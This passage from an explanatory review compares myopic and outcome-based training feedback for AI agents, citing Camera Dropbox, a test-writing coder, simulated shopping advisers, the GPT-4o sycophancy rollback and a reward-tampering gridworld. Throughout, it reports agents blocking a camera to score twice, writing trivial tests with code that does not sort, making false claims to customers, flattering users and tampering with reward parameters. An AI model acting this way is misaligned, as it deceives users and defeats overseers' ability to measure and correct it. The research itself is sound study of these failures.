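| 6. The agent plays out the whole task for real, and the evaluator computes the approval from the final reward just as ordinary RL would. | This recreates ordinary RL, with no benefit left. |

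The first method is very restrictive, because people can judge many plans that they could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and they count the approval in their main experiments as an example of it. The frozen model's completion is an example of the fourth, with the frozen model acting as the evaluator. That method blocks any reward hack that the evaluator would almost never complete. It may not block hacks that the evaluator might complete without realizing it, and a frozen language model reading a summary is easy to nudge into doing so. The fifth method still has one advantage over ordinary RL in the real world, because the agent has no reason to exploit anything that the simulator leaves out.

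The order is an argument backed by one experimental contrast, and testing the whole scale in a realistic setting was left to others. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took a first step in a small gridworld from the original study. Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded runs, one to predict how likely a move is to belong to intended behavior and the other to predict how likely it is to belong to a reward hack. The difference between the two predictions replaced ideal approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under ideal approval.

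That is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, while the original runs took about a million, and he points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most of his results also come from a single random seed. He did not try the fourth and fifth methods, and the loan experiment suggests that problems begin with those methods.

### Dependence on outcomes, whatever the clock shows

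The frozen model's approval counts as hindsight feedback because it depends on what the agent's summary causes, namely the frozen model's decision. Its timing makes it look like foresight, since it arrives before any bank has lent money and a developer could run the whole simulation before the summary goes anywhere.

Conversely, a rating can be foresight feedback even if it arrives long after the agent has acted. A research team might take a year to work out what a proposed action would probably lead to, and its rating is still foresight feedback as long as the team never looks at what actually happened. Farquhar and colleagues allow this kind of approval because training can use recorded actions and doesn't have to keep pace with the agent.

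Approval depends on outcomes if it would have been different had the same action led to different consequences, real or simulated. This test is more useful than the date. When an evaluator rates a summary by reading it, the rating doesn't depend on outcomes, because it stays the same whatever the decision-maker does next. The frozen model's approval does depend on them, because a different decision would have produced a different number.

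Basing approval on outcomes does harm only when the outcome measure rewards something unwanted that the agent can bring about. If the answers on file had always followed the applicants' cash flow, the frozen model's completions would have favored summaries that set out the finances clearly, and nationality would have added nothing. Similarly, in the pump example, approval after a tamper-proof reading led to a proper repair. Liang and colleagues deliberately use simulated outcomes to stop an adviser from profiting by false promises.

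Approval based on a forecast can also be unsafe. The third method doesn't require anyone to run the task to its end. But if traders in a prediction market notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality, they will correctly predict a high decision score, and the market price will reward the leak almost exactly as a simulation would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, a MONA agent becomes optimal for the task's own reward. They offer this as proof that a short horizon need not reduce performance. But when the task's reward is wrong, the optimal policy may be the reward hack, and a perfect forecast of reward would lead the agent to it.

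The content recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues regard this recommender as a special case of MONA in which approval is the only reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the prediction model to estimate how many clicks each post would get if it appeared on its own, so that the predictions exclude the influence of earlier posts. A model trained on clicks from users whom the recommender had already influenced could include that influence in its predictions. The recommender could then be rewarded for influencing users even if no one ever checked an outcome.

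## A camera-blocking gridworld: separating planning horizon from timing

The loan experiment kept the horizon at one step and changed what the approval depended on. Most comparisons of approval-direction with reward modeling change both, so either could explain why an approval-directed agent behaves better. One way to find out is to keep the feedback the same and vary only the horizon, as Farquhar and colleagues did in a small game called Camera Dropbox.

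### One box or two

The game is based on a toy model that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015. An agent pushes two boxes around a four-by-four grid with a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row faces the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. The designers want the agent to push in one box. But a box in the bottom row blocks the camera's view, so the agent can push in the other box without ending the episode and score a second time.

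The agent receives 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Farquhar and colleagues also keep an "ideal reward" that the agent never sees. It gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each additional box. With some made-up step counts, the two rewards compare as follows.

| What the agent does | Steps | Reward the agent receives | Ideal reward |
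|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes in one box | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Blocks the camera and pushes in both | 25 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Wanders around | 50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A second box adds 1 to the reward, while the penalties for all 50 steps total only 0.5. The agent therefore always receives more reward by blocking the camera, if it can fit the detour into the episode.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated an evaluator by computing the best policy for the ideal reward in advance and using the value of each position under that policy as the approval. That value is a perfect forecast of how well the intended plan will go from that position, and the agent cannot change it.

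### Lengthening the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues set the horizon with value iteration, a method that works backward from the end of a plan. Let $W_k(s)$ be the most reward the agent can expect from position $s$ when only the next $k$ steps count. The method starts with $W_0(s) = 0$ for every position, and each update computes

$$W_k(s) = \max_a \left( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[W_{k-1}(s')\right] \right)$$

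where $s'$ is the next position and $r$ includes the approval. Each update adds one more step of reward to what the agent takes into account. After one update the agent is a MONA agent, and after 50 it is an ordinary RL agent.

With the perfect forecast, the one-step agent pushed in a single box and left the camera alone. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. The approval function was the same at every horizon, so the increase came from the longer horizon.

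Moving a box in front of the camera brings no reward until several moves later, when the second box goes in. A one-step agent doesn't count that later reward, and the forecast gives it no reason to make the detour. An agent with a long enough horizon weighs a whole extra point against the loss of a few hundredths for the additional steps.

The longest safe planning horizon therefore depends on how long the hack takes. In a version of the game with four semi-translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. In practice, developers won't know how complicated the simplest hack is, and Farquhar and colleagues advise them to estimate conservatively.

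The one-step agent might have behaved well only because it never discovered that it could block the camera. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch. They show the best of three runs and say the others looked similar.

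### When the forecast is noisy

Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the approval. As the noise increased, the one-step agent did the task less consistently, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Agents with too short a horizon failed at the task, those with a somewhat longer one did what the designers wanted, and those with a still longer one blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave strong performance without any hacking.

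The size of the rewards helps explain why noise hurts a one-step agent so much. Being one step closer to the goal raises a position's value by only 0.01. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is ten times as large, so a one-step agent may well move back and forth between two positions that happen to have high ratings. If an agent counts the real reward over several steps, the full point for a box can outweigh the noise.

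Agents that received no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they were better at avoiding the hack than agents with very noisy approval. In this game, then, most of the safety comes from the short horizon, and approval helps a short-horizon agent solve the task.

However, the noise is a generous model of human error because it is random. A real evaluator may make the same mistake every time, like the reward model that overrated cheap parts in the pump example. A real evaluator also can't solve the task in advance.

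### Identical feedback in the test-writing task

The test-writing experiment, in which a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them, makes the same comparison without a perfect forecast. Another language model scored each test for validity and correctness but ignored whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. The ordinary RL and MONA agents received the same rewards, but only ordinary RL also counted the code's score toward the tests.

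After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but the ordinary RL agent's tests were already narrower. For a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of each word in a string, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary RL agent was clearly hacking. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already in order, and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's function sorted the list. Leaving out the call to the sorting function saved the ordinary RL agent eight characters, or 0.016 points.

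Both agents tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced them, because easy tests increase reward one step later. As a result, the ordinary RL agent had the higher recorded score, even though MONA wrote the better programs.

This is good evidence about the horizon, but Farquhar and colleagues think their instructions affected what Gemini explored. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Even with a short horizon, the agent could still use a simpler hack in the second step by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

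### What counts as a step

A longer horizon usually brings more reward and more risk, but there are exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with one choice, up or down, followed by three rewards. An agent that looks one step ahead goes up and collects 91 in total, the best possible result. An agent that looks two steps ahead goes down and collects −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 for going up, and −1, 10 and −100 for going down, produce this pattern. The one-step agent compares 1 for up with −1 for down, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9. An agent that looks three steps ahead would go up. So a developer can't assume that each cut to the horizon makes the agent a little weaker and a little safer.

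The horizon's effect also depends on how much the agent can do in one step. If a step is a day's work on a computer, an agent with a horizon of one step can still carry out an elaborate scheme. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps much too small for any one of them to do unacceptable harm, and small enough for the evaluator to judge accurately.

The agent may have some control over this too. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a learned reward model scored each step of a language model's reasoning. One version of the training penalized answers with more steps more heavily, and the language model learned to write its whole answer as one step, which left no separate steps to score. A short horizon can limit an agent only if something other than the agent decides where a step ends.

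### The case against short horizons

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, partly because it makes the evaluator's job harder. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under ordinary RL, the evaluator can give it 0 for now and reward it when a reply shows how the email was received. Under myopic training, the evaluator has to judge the email immediately. Similarly, in Go, the evaluator would have to know how good every move is instead of just checking who won. Ngo concludes that the evaluator would have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a large margin.

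Defenders of myopic training admit that this is a handicap. They reply that someone has to predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to grade an action, and that they'd rather not leave the prediction to an agent they don't trust. They also hope to make the evaluator stronger than the agent, for example by having other AI systems help a human evaluator.

Ngo also argues that myopic training doesn't stop an agent from planning far ahead. Take any approval function $F(s,a)$ and define a reward

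$$R(s,a,s') = F(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} F(s',a')$$

Now train an agent with a long horizon on $R$. The value $Q$ of its best plan satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Substituting $F$ for $Q$ cancels the two maximum terms, so $F$ is a solution. The long-horizon agent therefore has the same best policy as a myopic agent trained on $F$. If $F$ is a good forecast of distant results, either agent may need to think about those results to score well.

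In Camera Dropbox, an agent with a long horizon and the ideal reward would also push in just one box. The long-horizon agents went wrong because they could plan far enough ahead to collect a flawed reward of 1 for every box, which the designers had deliberately left in place. Myopic training is valuable to the extent that people are better at judging individual steps than at writing rewards that stay reliable when an agent optimizes them over many steps.

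Defenders of approval-directed agents argue that small errors in a reward can make a disaster optimal, while small errors in approval usually can't. Their example is an agent in a boat-racing game that went around in circles to collect points, which a person rating each move would not have approved. Ngo replies that the same person could have given circling a low reward. He also thinks that an evaluator who wants to train a highly capable agent will have to rate actions by their predicted outcomes, which brings back much the same problems. The central disagreement is whether people can recognize a good step without estimating where it leads.

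Ngo acknowledges that the equivalence breaks down if the agent can interfere with its own training. An agent with a long horizon then has a reason to seek out situations where it can raise its score. Ngo doubts that this matters much for tampering with the training code. He thinks such tampering is too hard to discover by accident, so an agent that managed it would already have wanted to, and a different horizon in training would hardly help. Camera Dropbox has an easy form of tampering built in, so it can't show how often real agents would discover one by accident.

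Ngo takes manipulation of people more seriously but thinks myopic agents would do it too. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, planning to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the evaluator has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough to show why the book will sell, it may contain the propaganda and influence the evaluator. Ngo argues that a prediction too vague to have this effect would also be too vague to train an agent that can write a bestseller.

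This objection is strongest for evaluators who predict in detail what the agent will do next. The prediction market that might reward a leaky loan summary has a similar weakness. The objection applies less to an evaluator who judges each paragraph on its own, but that evaluator will miss some good plans. Ngo's argument also depends on persuasive details being as easy to predict as useful ones, which nobody has shown. Letting the evaluator see the whole book before rating each paragraph would make the job easier, but the agent could then influence the evaluator with the actual text.

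### Replacing the perfect forecast with a learned one

Myopic training is practical only if someone can supply good enough forecasts. Heath tested his learned approval in Camera Dropbox and compared the results with data that Farquhar and colleagues had released from their own neural-network runs.

| Agent | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
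| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence about the effect of the planning horizon than the value-iteration results are. Heath describes the ordinary RL agent in these runs as maximizing only the game's reward, so the two agents differed in their feedback as well as their horizon.

In the last row, the agent did neither about 88 percent of the time. Its average ideal reward was −0.363, not far above the −0.50 for wandering until time runs out. Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, so an agent that manages the easier task about one time in eight would rarely manage the harder one, even if the approval encouraged it.

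A fairer test would compare this agent with an ordinary RL agent trained for just as short a time. If that agent never blocked the camera either, the absence of blocking here would be no evidence about the effect of the learned approval. Heath says longer training might either improve performance or bring back hacking.

Relying on one seed is a separate problem. Suppose a fraction $p$ of training runs with this method would end in hacking. A single run is then clean with probability $1-p$, so at the 95 percent confidence level, one clean run rules out only values of $p$ above 95 percent. Ten clean runs would rule out values above about 26 percent. Heath tried other settings for the learned approval, and none brought back strong hacking, but all those runs were short. Running more seeds for the same length of time would still not show whether the agents were safe or had just not learned enough.

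Other experiments have trained models for long enough to exploit a learned judge. In *Stop Summation*, adding up the scores of later steps led the language model to produce more and more steps that looked like thinking and fewer that solved the problem. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that this effect was much smaller when training counted only the lowest later score. That rule still includes later scores, but a model can no longer make up for a bad step by adding several that the judge scores highly. Both the number of later scores and the way training combines them can therefore matter.

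*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that edits videos. Its training combined a judge's score for each turn with a reward for the final result. After the 30th update, the judge's scores kept rising while the results got worse. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight of the judge's scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely solved the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 for training on results alone.

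This solution does the opposite of MONA by dropping the step-by-step judgments and relying on the outcome reward. It works if that reward measures what people want. In Camera Dropbox, relying on it late in training would have taught the agent to block the camera.

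## A shopping adviser: when feedback before outcomes is worse

In Camera Dropbox, the agent could interfere with the camera that recorded the outcome. A shopping adviser has less power over outcomes, since it can mislead a customer about a television but can't change the television. Liang and colleagues trained such advisers. Those that learned from ratings given right after the conversation made false claims, and on average their customers would have done better to buy nothing. Those that learned from ratings given after the purchase were more honest and more useful. This is the opposite of the result from the loan applications, where basing approval on outcomes brought the unwanted behavior back.

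### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. Only the adviser can see the full specifications. The customer leaves the conversation in some state of mind $z$, which covers what they now believe and what they will do next. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, including which televisions have 8K, and let $\theta$ be the customer's preferences. Then $EU(s, z; \theta)$ is the customer's expected utility from acting on $z$ in world $s$, counting everything that happens afterward, with later rewards discounted.

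Liang and colleagues define the foresight value of a conversation by averaging this utility over the customer's own belief $b$ about the world:

$$\overrightarrow{V}(z; \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z; \theta)\right]$$

For the hindsight value, they average it over the belief $P^W$ of a world model, a separate model that simulates what happens next:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z; \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\left[EU(s, z; \theta)\right]$$

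Here $z^W$ is the information the world model uses. Developers can keep the adviser's words out of it by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The customer's state of mind $z$ still appears in both formulas, because the customer acts on what the adviser told them no matter who evaluates. The formulas differ only in whose belief about the televisions is used in the evaluation.

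Suppose a suitable television is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. An honest adviser says that none of the sets has 8K, the customer leaves, and the conversation is worth 0 by either formula. A dishonest adviser says that the cheapest set has 8K, and the customer, 90 percent convinced, buys it. The foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If the world model includes the correct specifications, the hindsight value is −1. Even if the world model is badly informed and gives the set a 30 percent chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and the adviser cannot raise it by being more persuasive.

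In terms of causal paths, immediate feedback gives the adviser this route to a high rating:

$$\text{words} \to \text{customer's belief} \to \text{rating}$$

With hindsight, the main route runs through what the customer does and gets:

$$\text{words} \to \text{purchase} \to \text{outcome} \to \text{rating}$$

An adviser can benefit from the first route just by making the customer optimistic, so the forecast itself becomes a target. To benefit from the second, it has to steer the customer to a purchase that turns out well in the simulation.

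The simulation can still be wrong. If the world model gave the television a 60 percent chance of having 8K, selling it would score 0.2, which is more than honesty would score. The frozen reward model in the pump example had the same weakness.

### Training the adviser

Liang and colleagues built three settings: a shop, a restaurant guide and an online course guide. Each scenario has three options, each with a price and eight features that can be present, absent or unspecified. The adviser sees all of this, while the customer sees at most the prices. The advisers were two small language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. It compared conversations with two advisers and chose the service it preferred, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each setting.

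In one condition, the simulated customer made this choice straight after the conversations. Under "partial hindsight", it first received limited information about how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the item met the customer's requirement. Under "oracle hindsight", it first received all the outcome information.

The experimenters measured true utility separately. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys an item that fails their requirement gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. In one scenario, two televisions had 8K resolution, at \$1,438 and \$1,860, so buying the cheaper one gave a utility of 1 and buying the more expensive one gave 0.77. A third cost \$1,010 and had no stated resolution. The adviser trained on immediate feedback recommended this one and described it as 8K. The adviser trained with partial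 hindsight recommended the \$1,438 television.

The averages differ in the same way. Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility was −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 but utility was 0.18. When the adviser's own small model replaced Llama-3.1-70B as the world model, utility fell to 0.12. This supports the claim that a mediocre simulation is good enough, provided the adviser's words can't affect it. Immediate satisfaction also rose while utility fell for restaurants and courses.

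These figures come from runs of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which train a reward model under both kinds of feedback. The study therefore compares the timing of feedback within reward modeling, rather than reward modeling as a whole with approval-direction. It still matters for approval-direction, because an approval-directed adviser rated by a persuadable customer would maximize the same foresight value.

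Liang and colleagues also used DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. With DPO, immediate feedback gave a utility of −0.51, significantly better than the −0.71 with PPO, while partial hindsight gave 0.18 with either method. This is probably because PPO lets the adviser try new answers against the reward model and so find more of the claims that customers like to hear.

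A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the adviser had learned. The researchers took the cheapest item in each scenario and varied whether it had the feature the customer wanted. When the feature was absent, training on immediate satisfaction raised the share of answers claiming it was present from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. When the specifications didn't mention the feature, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mostly weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims, and had damaged the beliefs less. Better product information would therefore not be enough to make such an adviser honest.

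### Two hundred shoppers

Simulated customers might be easier to fool than people, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online. They assigned ten people to each adviser in each of ten shopping scenarios. Both advisers were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

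| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At first, people liked the two advisers about equally. For the adviser trained on immediate feedback, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had a slight reason to choose the adviser that most buyers regretted listening to.

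The differences in the other three rows are large and statistically significant, but they come from only ten scenarios, while the simulated tests covered 1,200. The answers were also generated in advance, so people saw only a small sample of each adviser's behavior. To check the simulated customer, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten other scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as Llama-3.1-70B every time, and the model's purchases matched people's in 95 percent of cases.

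The better result with hindsight may owe more to the information participants received, and to its independence from the adviser, than to the delay. Their hindsight came minutes after the conversation and consisted of one fact about the product, which a rater who had the specifications could have known before anyone bought anything. Participants who gave immediate feedback had only the adviser to rely on for the hidden features, so the experiment compares forecasts made without that fact to judgments made with it.

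*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small field study that supports the same conclusion. Eight people rated chatbot conversations through a browser extension, which prompted them to rate a conversation again when it detected a related later event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. The study collected 71 second ratings in two weeks. Where trust changed, it mostly fell, which participants attributed more to checking other sources and revisiting their options than to the passage of time. With eight participants, this is only suggestive, and the later event doesn't prove that anyone had followed the chatbot's advice.

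### How much hindsight is enough

Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about longer hindsight. Suppose an evaluator compares two courses of events, $o$ and $\bar{o}$, that start from the same information, and sees $N$ steps beyond the end of each conversation. Let $R$ be the total reward of a course of events and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. The theorem assumes that each step's reward lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, that $\gamma$ is below 1, and that the evaluator is "Boltzmann-rational". Such an evaluator usually picks the option with the higher total but makes mistakes, more often when the totals are close. The probability that they prefer $o$ then lies in the range

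$$\sigma\left(\beta\left(R(o) - R(\bar{o}) \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The last term is the most that the unseen future could still change the comparison. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards span one point, it is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty. With enough hindsight, then, the feedback comes as close as one likes to that of an evaluator who has seen everything.

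The proof only bounds the part of the future that the evaluator hasn't seen yet. It doesn't cover persuasion or an agent that can falsify what the evaluator sees. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator can tell from their observations how well things went. If an agent has blocked a sensor, fifty more steps of false readings won't help the evaluator judge the outcome.

Honest observations can still leave out what matters, as one of the study's failures shows. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at \$950 and \$770, and there was no information about the racks on a third, at \$584. The adviser trained with partial hindsight said that the \$950 machine was the only suitable one. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so the outcome gave the customer no reason to complain. Its true utility was $770/950$, or 0.81, because a suitable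 machine was available for \$180 less. Years of using the dishwasher wouldn't have revealed this, because the customer needed information about the \$770 machine.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues had analyzed evaluators with a partial view a year earlier, in the paper with the agent that hides error messages. Their evaluators judge after the fact but see only some of the facts. For each course of events, let $G$ be its true value and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the evaluator infers from what they see. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short. Averaged over everything a policy $\pi$ does, these give

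$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

where $J$ is how good the policy is and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is how good it looks.

A policy that only looks the best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the policy that is truly the best, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues use "deceptive inflation" for a policy that looks better by increasing overestimation, and "overjustification" for one that sacrifices true value to reduce underestimation. They prove that, if the same state always produces the same observation, training on such feedback leads to at least one of the two whenever it picks a wrong policy in this way.

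Overjustification is the less obvious failure. Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs a software package, where the log shows nothing if all goes well. A skeptical evaluator takes the empty log to mean that the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

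Lang and colleagues' model assumes that the evaluator's observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent does. It therefore leaves out the agent's reports on its own results, which are central to the shop example. Liang and colleagues say that Lang and colleagues ignore what happens to the user after the interaction. Their own paper describes people who misjudge the future because someone has persuaded them to, while Lang and colleagues describe people who misjudge the past because they can't see all of it.

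Later work tries to correct the feedback instead of improving the evaluator's view. If developers know what an evaluator thought the AI did, they can apply the rating to that behavior. In an early robotics experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests treating their praise as praise for grasping. In the shop, a customer's early enthusiasm would count in favor of the 8K television they thought they were getting.

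Lang and colleagues tried a simple version in four small test cases. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, and training that took the evaluator's limited view into account found it in three. In the fourth, several sets of preferences would have produced the same feedback, so even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs couldn't determine what the evaluator wanted. Lang and Forré work out when this ambiguity disappears. They also allow the belief model to be inexact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent the true one. They propose building such models from large pretrained models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

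### Whether the two results conflict

Farquhar and colleagues respond to *RLHS* in their own paper. They class sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as single-step reward hacking, which their method doesn't solve. But they think hindsight feedback encourages multi-step reward hacking, and they point to the frozen-model version of the loan experiment. For future systems that surpass people, they think it is safer to keep foresight feedback and address single-step hacking in other ways, such as giving evaluators better tools and assistance.

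The two experimental results can both be true because they concern different causal paths. In the shop, the adviser could shape the forecast but not the product, and the outcome measure recorded what the customer wanted. In the loan task, the outcome measure rewarded the unwanted behavior, while the rater who only read the summaries did not. In each experiment, one path to reward can be exploited, and the kind of feedback that avoids that path does better. The pump example has both kinds of path, one through the agent's pitch and one through the sensor, which can be blocked.

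The shop example does count against ranking safety simply by how much approval depends on outcomes. Heath reads Farquhar and colleagues as conjecturing that safety falls steadily as approval depends more on what the agent achieves. That can't hold in general if the evaluator relies on the agent for the facts. But Farquhar and colleagues call their order rough, and they are mainly concerned with multi-step hacking, which the shop's short conversations leave little room for.

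The distinction between single-step and multi-step hacking, already debatable in the loan task, doesn't settle which timing of feedback is safer in the shopping task either. The adviser concealed the cheaper dishwasher with a single misleading answer, and hindsight feedback didn't prevent it. A more informative question is whether the agent can influence what the evaluator believes, what the outcome measure records, or both.

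Liang and colleagues expect hindsight feedback to improve as world models become more capable, since evaluators will see more accurate simulations. Farquhar and colleagues expect more capable agents to find strategies whose outcomes look good to people but aren't. The shopping experiment can't settle this disagreement, because its adviser couldn't affect the simulation. Two changes would help. If the adviser wrote the product descriptions that the world model reads, it could influence the simulated outcome, and hindsight feedback might lose its advantage. If immediate evaluators could see the product specifications, foresight feedback might work as well as hindsight.

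### Immediate ratings outside the shop

The shop used two small models, and more capable ones might respond to immediate feedback differently. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of various sizes, using the satisfaction of simulated users as the reward. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded short-sighted answers. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a life coach (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when acting as a general chatbot giving advice on things like smoking to lose weight (+0.81) and when answering political questions (+0.72).

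In the life-coach setting, the larger models found harmless answers that pleased users just as well. Immediate feedback seems to do less damage where honest answers can earn ratings as high as dishonest ones, which is hard in a shop where nothing meets the customer's requirement. All these models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the correlations may not hold for the far larger systems most people use.

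One such system had a well-documented problem with immediate ratings. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse.

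This is weaker evidence than the shop experiment. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said other changes, including ones to memory and training data, may have contributed. It didn't publish a comparison with and without the new signal. It also said thumbs-down ratings are often useful, since they usually mean something went wrong.

It is clearer why nobody stopped the update. A small group of users tried the new model before release, and OpenAI judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and their preferences in side-by-side comparisons. Those results looked good. Immediate ratings that favor agreeable answers in training will also favor them in a test, so the test could hardly reveal the problem. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and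 later called this the wrong decision. The experts' unease gives some support to Farquhar and colleagues, because informed judges noticed a problem before seeing how the advice turned out.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Feedback on long-term satisfaction is a form of hindsight that uses real outcomes instead of simulated ones. But weeks of conversation may change the person who then gives the rating, which is the kind of multi-step influence that worries Farquhar and colleagues. Liang and colleagues avoid it by keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt. This is easy when the question is whether a television has 8K resolution, but much harder when the question is how weeks of flattery have affected someone.

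## Rocks and diamonds: when the reward model is still being trained

If a company keeps collecting user ratings after a release, its product can shape the ratings used to train the next version. Developers using reward modeling can avoid this by collecting all the feedback before the agent acts, or accept the risk and keep updating the reward model while the agent works. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the choice with an envelope. An agent can't alter its goal if the goal is the reward somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, but it can write the note itself if the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour.

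### A reward function the agent can reach

In their reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a small gridworld in which the reward function can still change. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its reward at time $t$ depends on what lies in a goal area:

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

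Each parameter $\Theta$ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but both parameters start with the wrong sign, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. The user stands on the direct route from the agent to the stones. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user sets both parameters correctly. The agent can also flip each parameter itself by stepping on a special square.

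The agent can therefore tamper in two ways. It can walk around the user, which is feedback tampering because it stops the correction from arriving. It can also step on the special squares, which directly tampers with the program that computes the reward.

The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. Suppose the goal area has room for all three. A standard RL agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything, which earns it 3 per time step. By the user's standard, the result is worth $1 - 2 = -1$. With $A$ for actions and $S$ for states of the world, the route that makes this possible is

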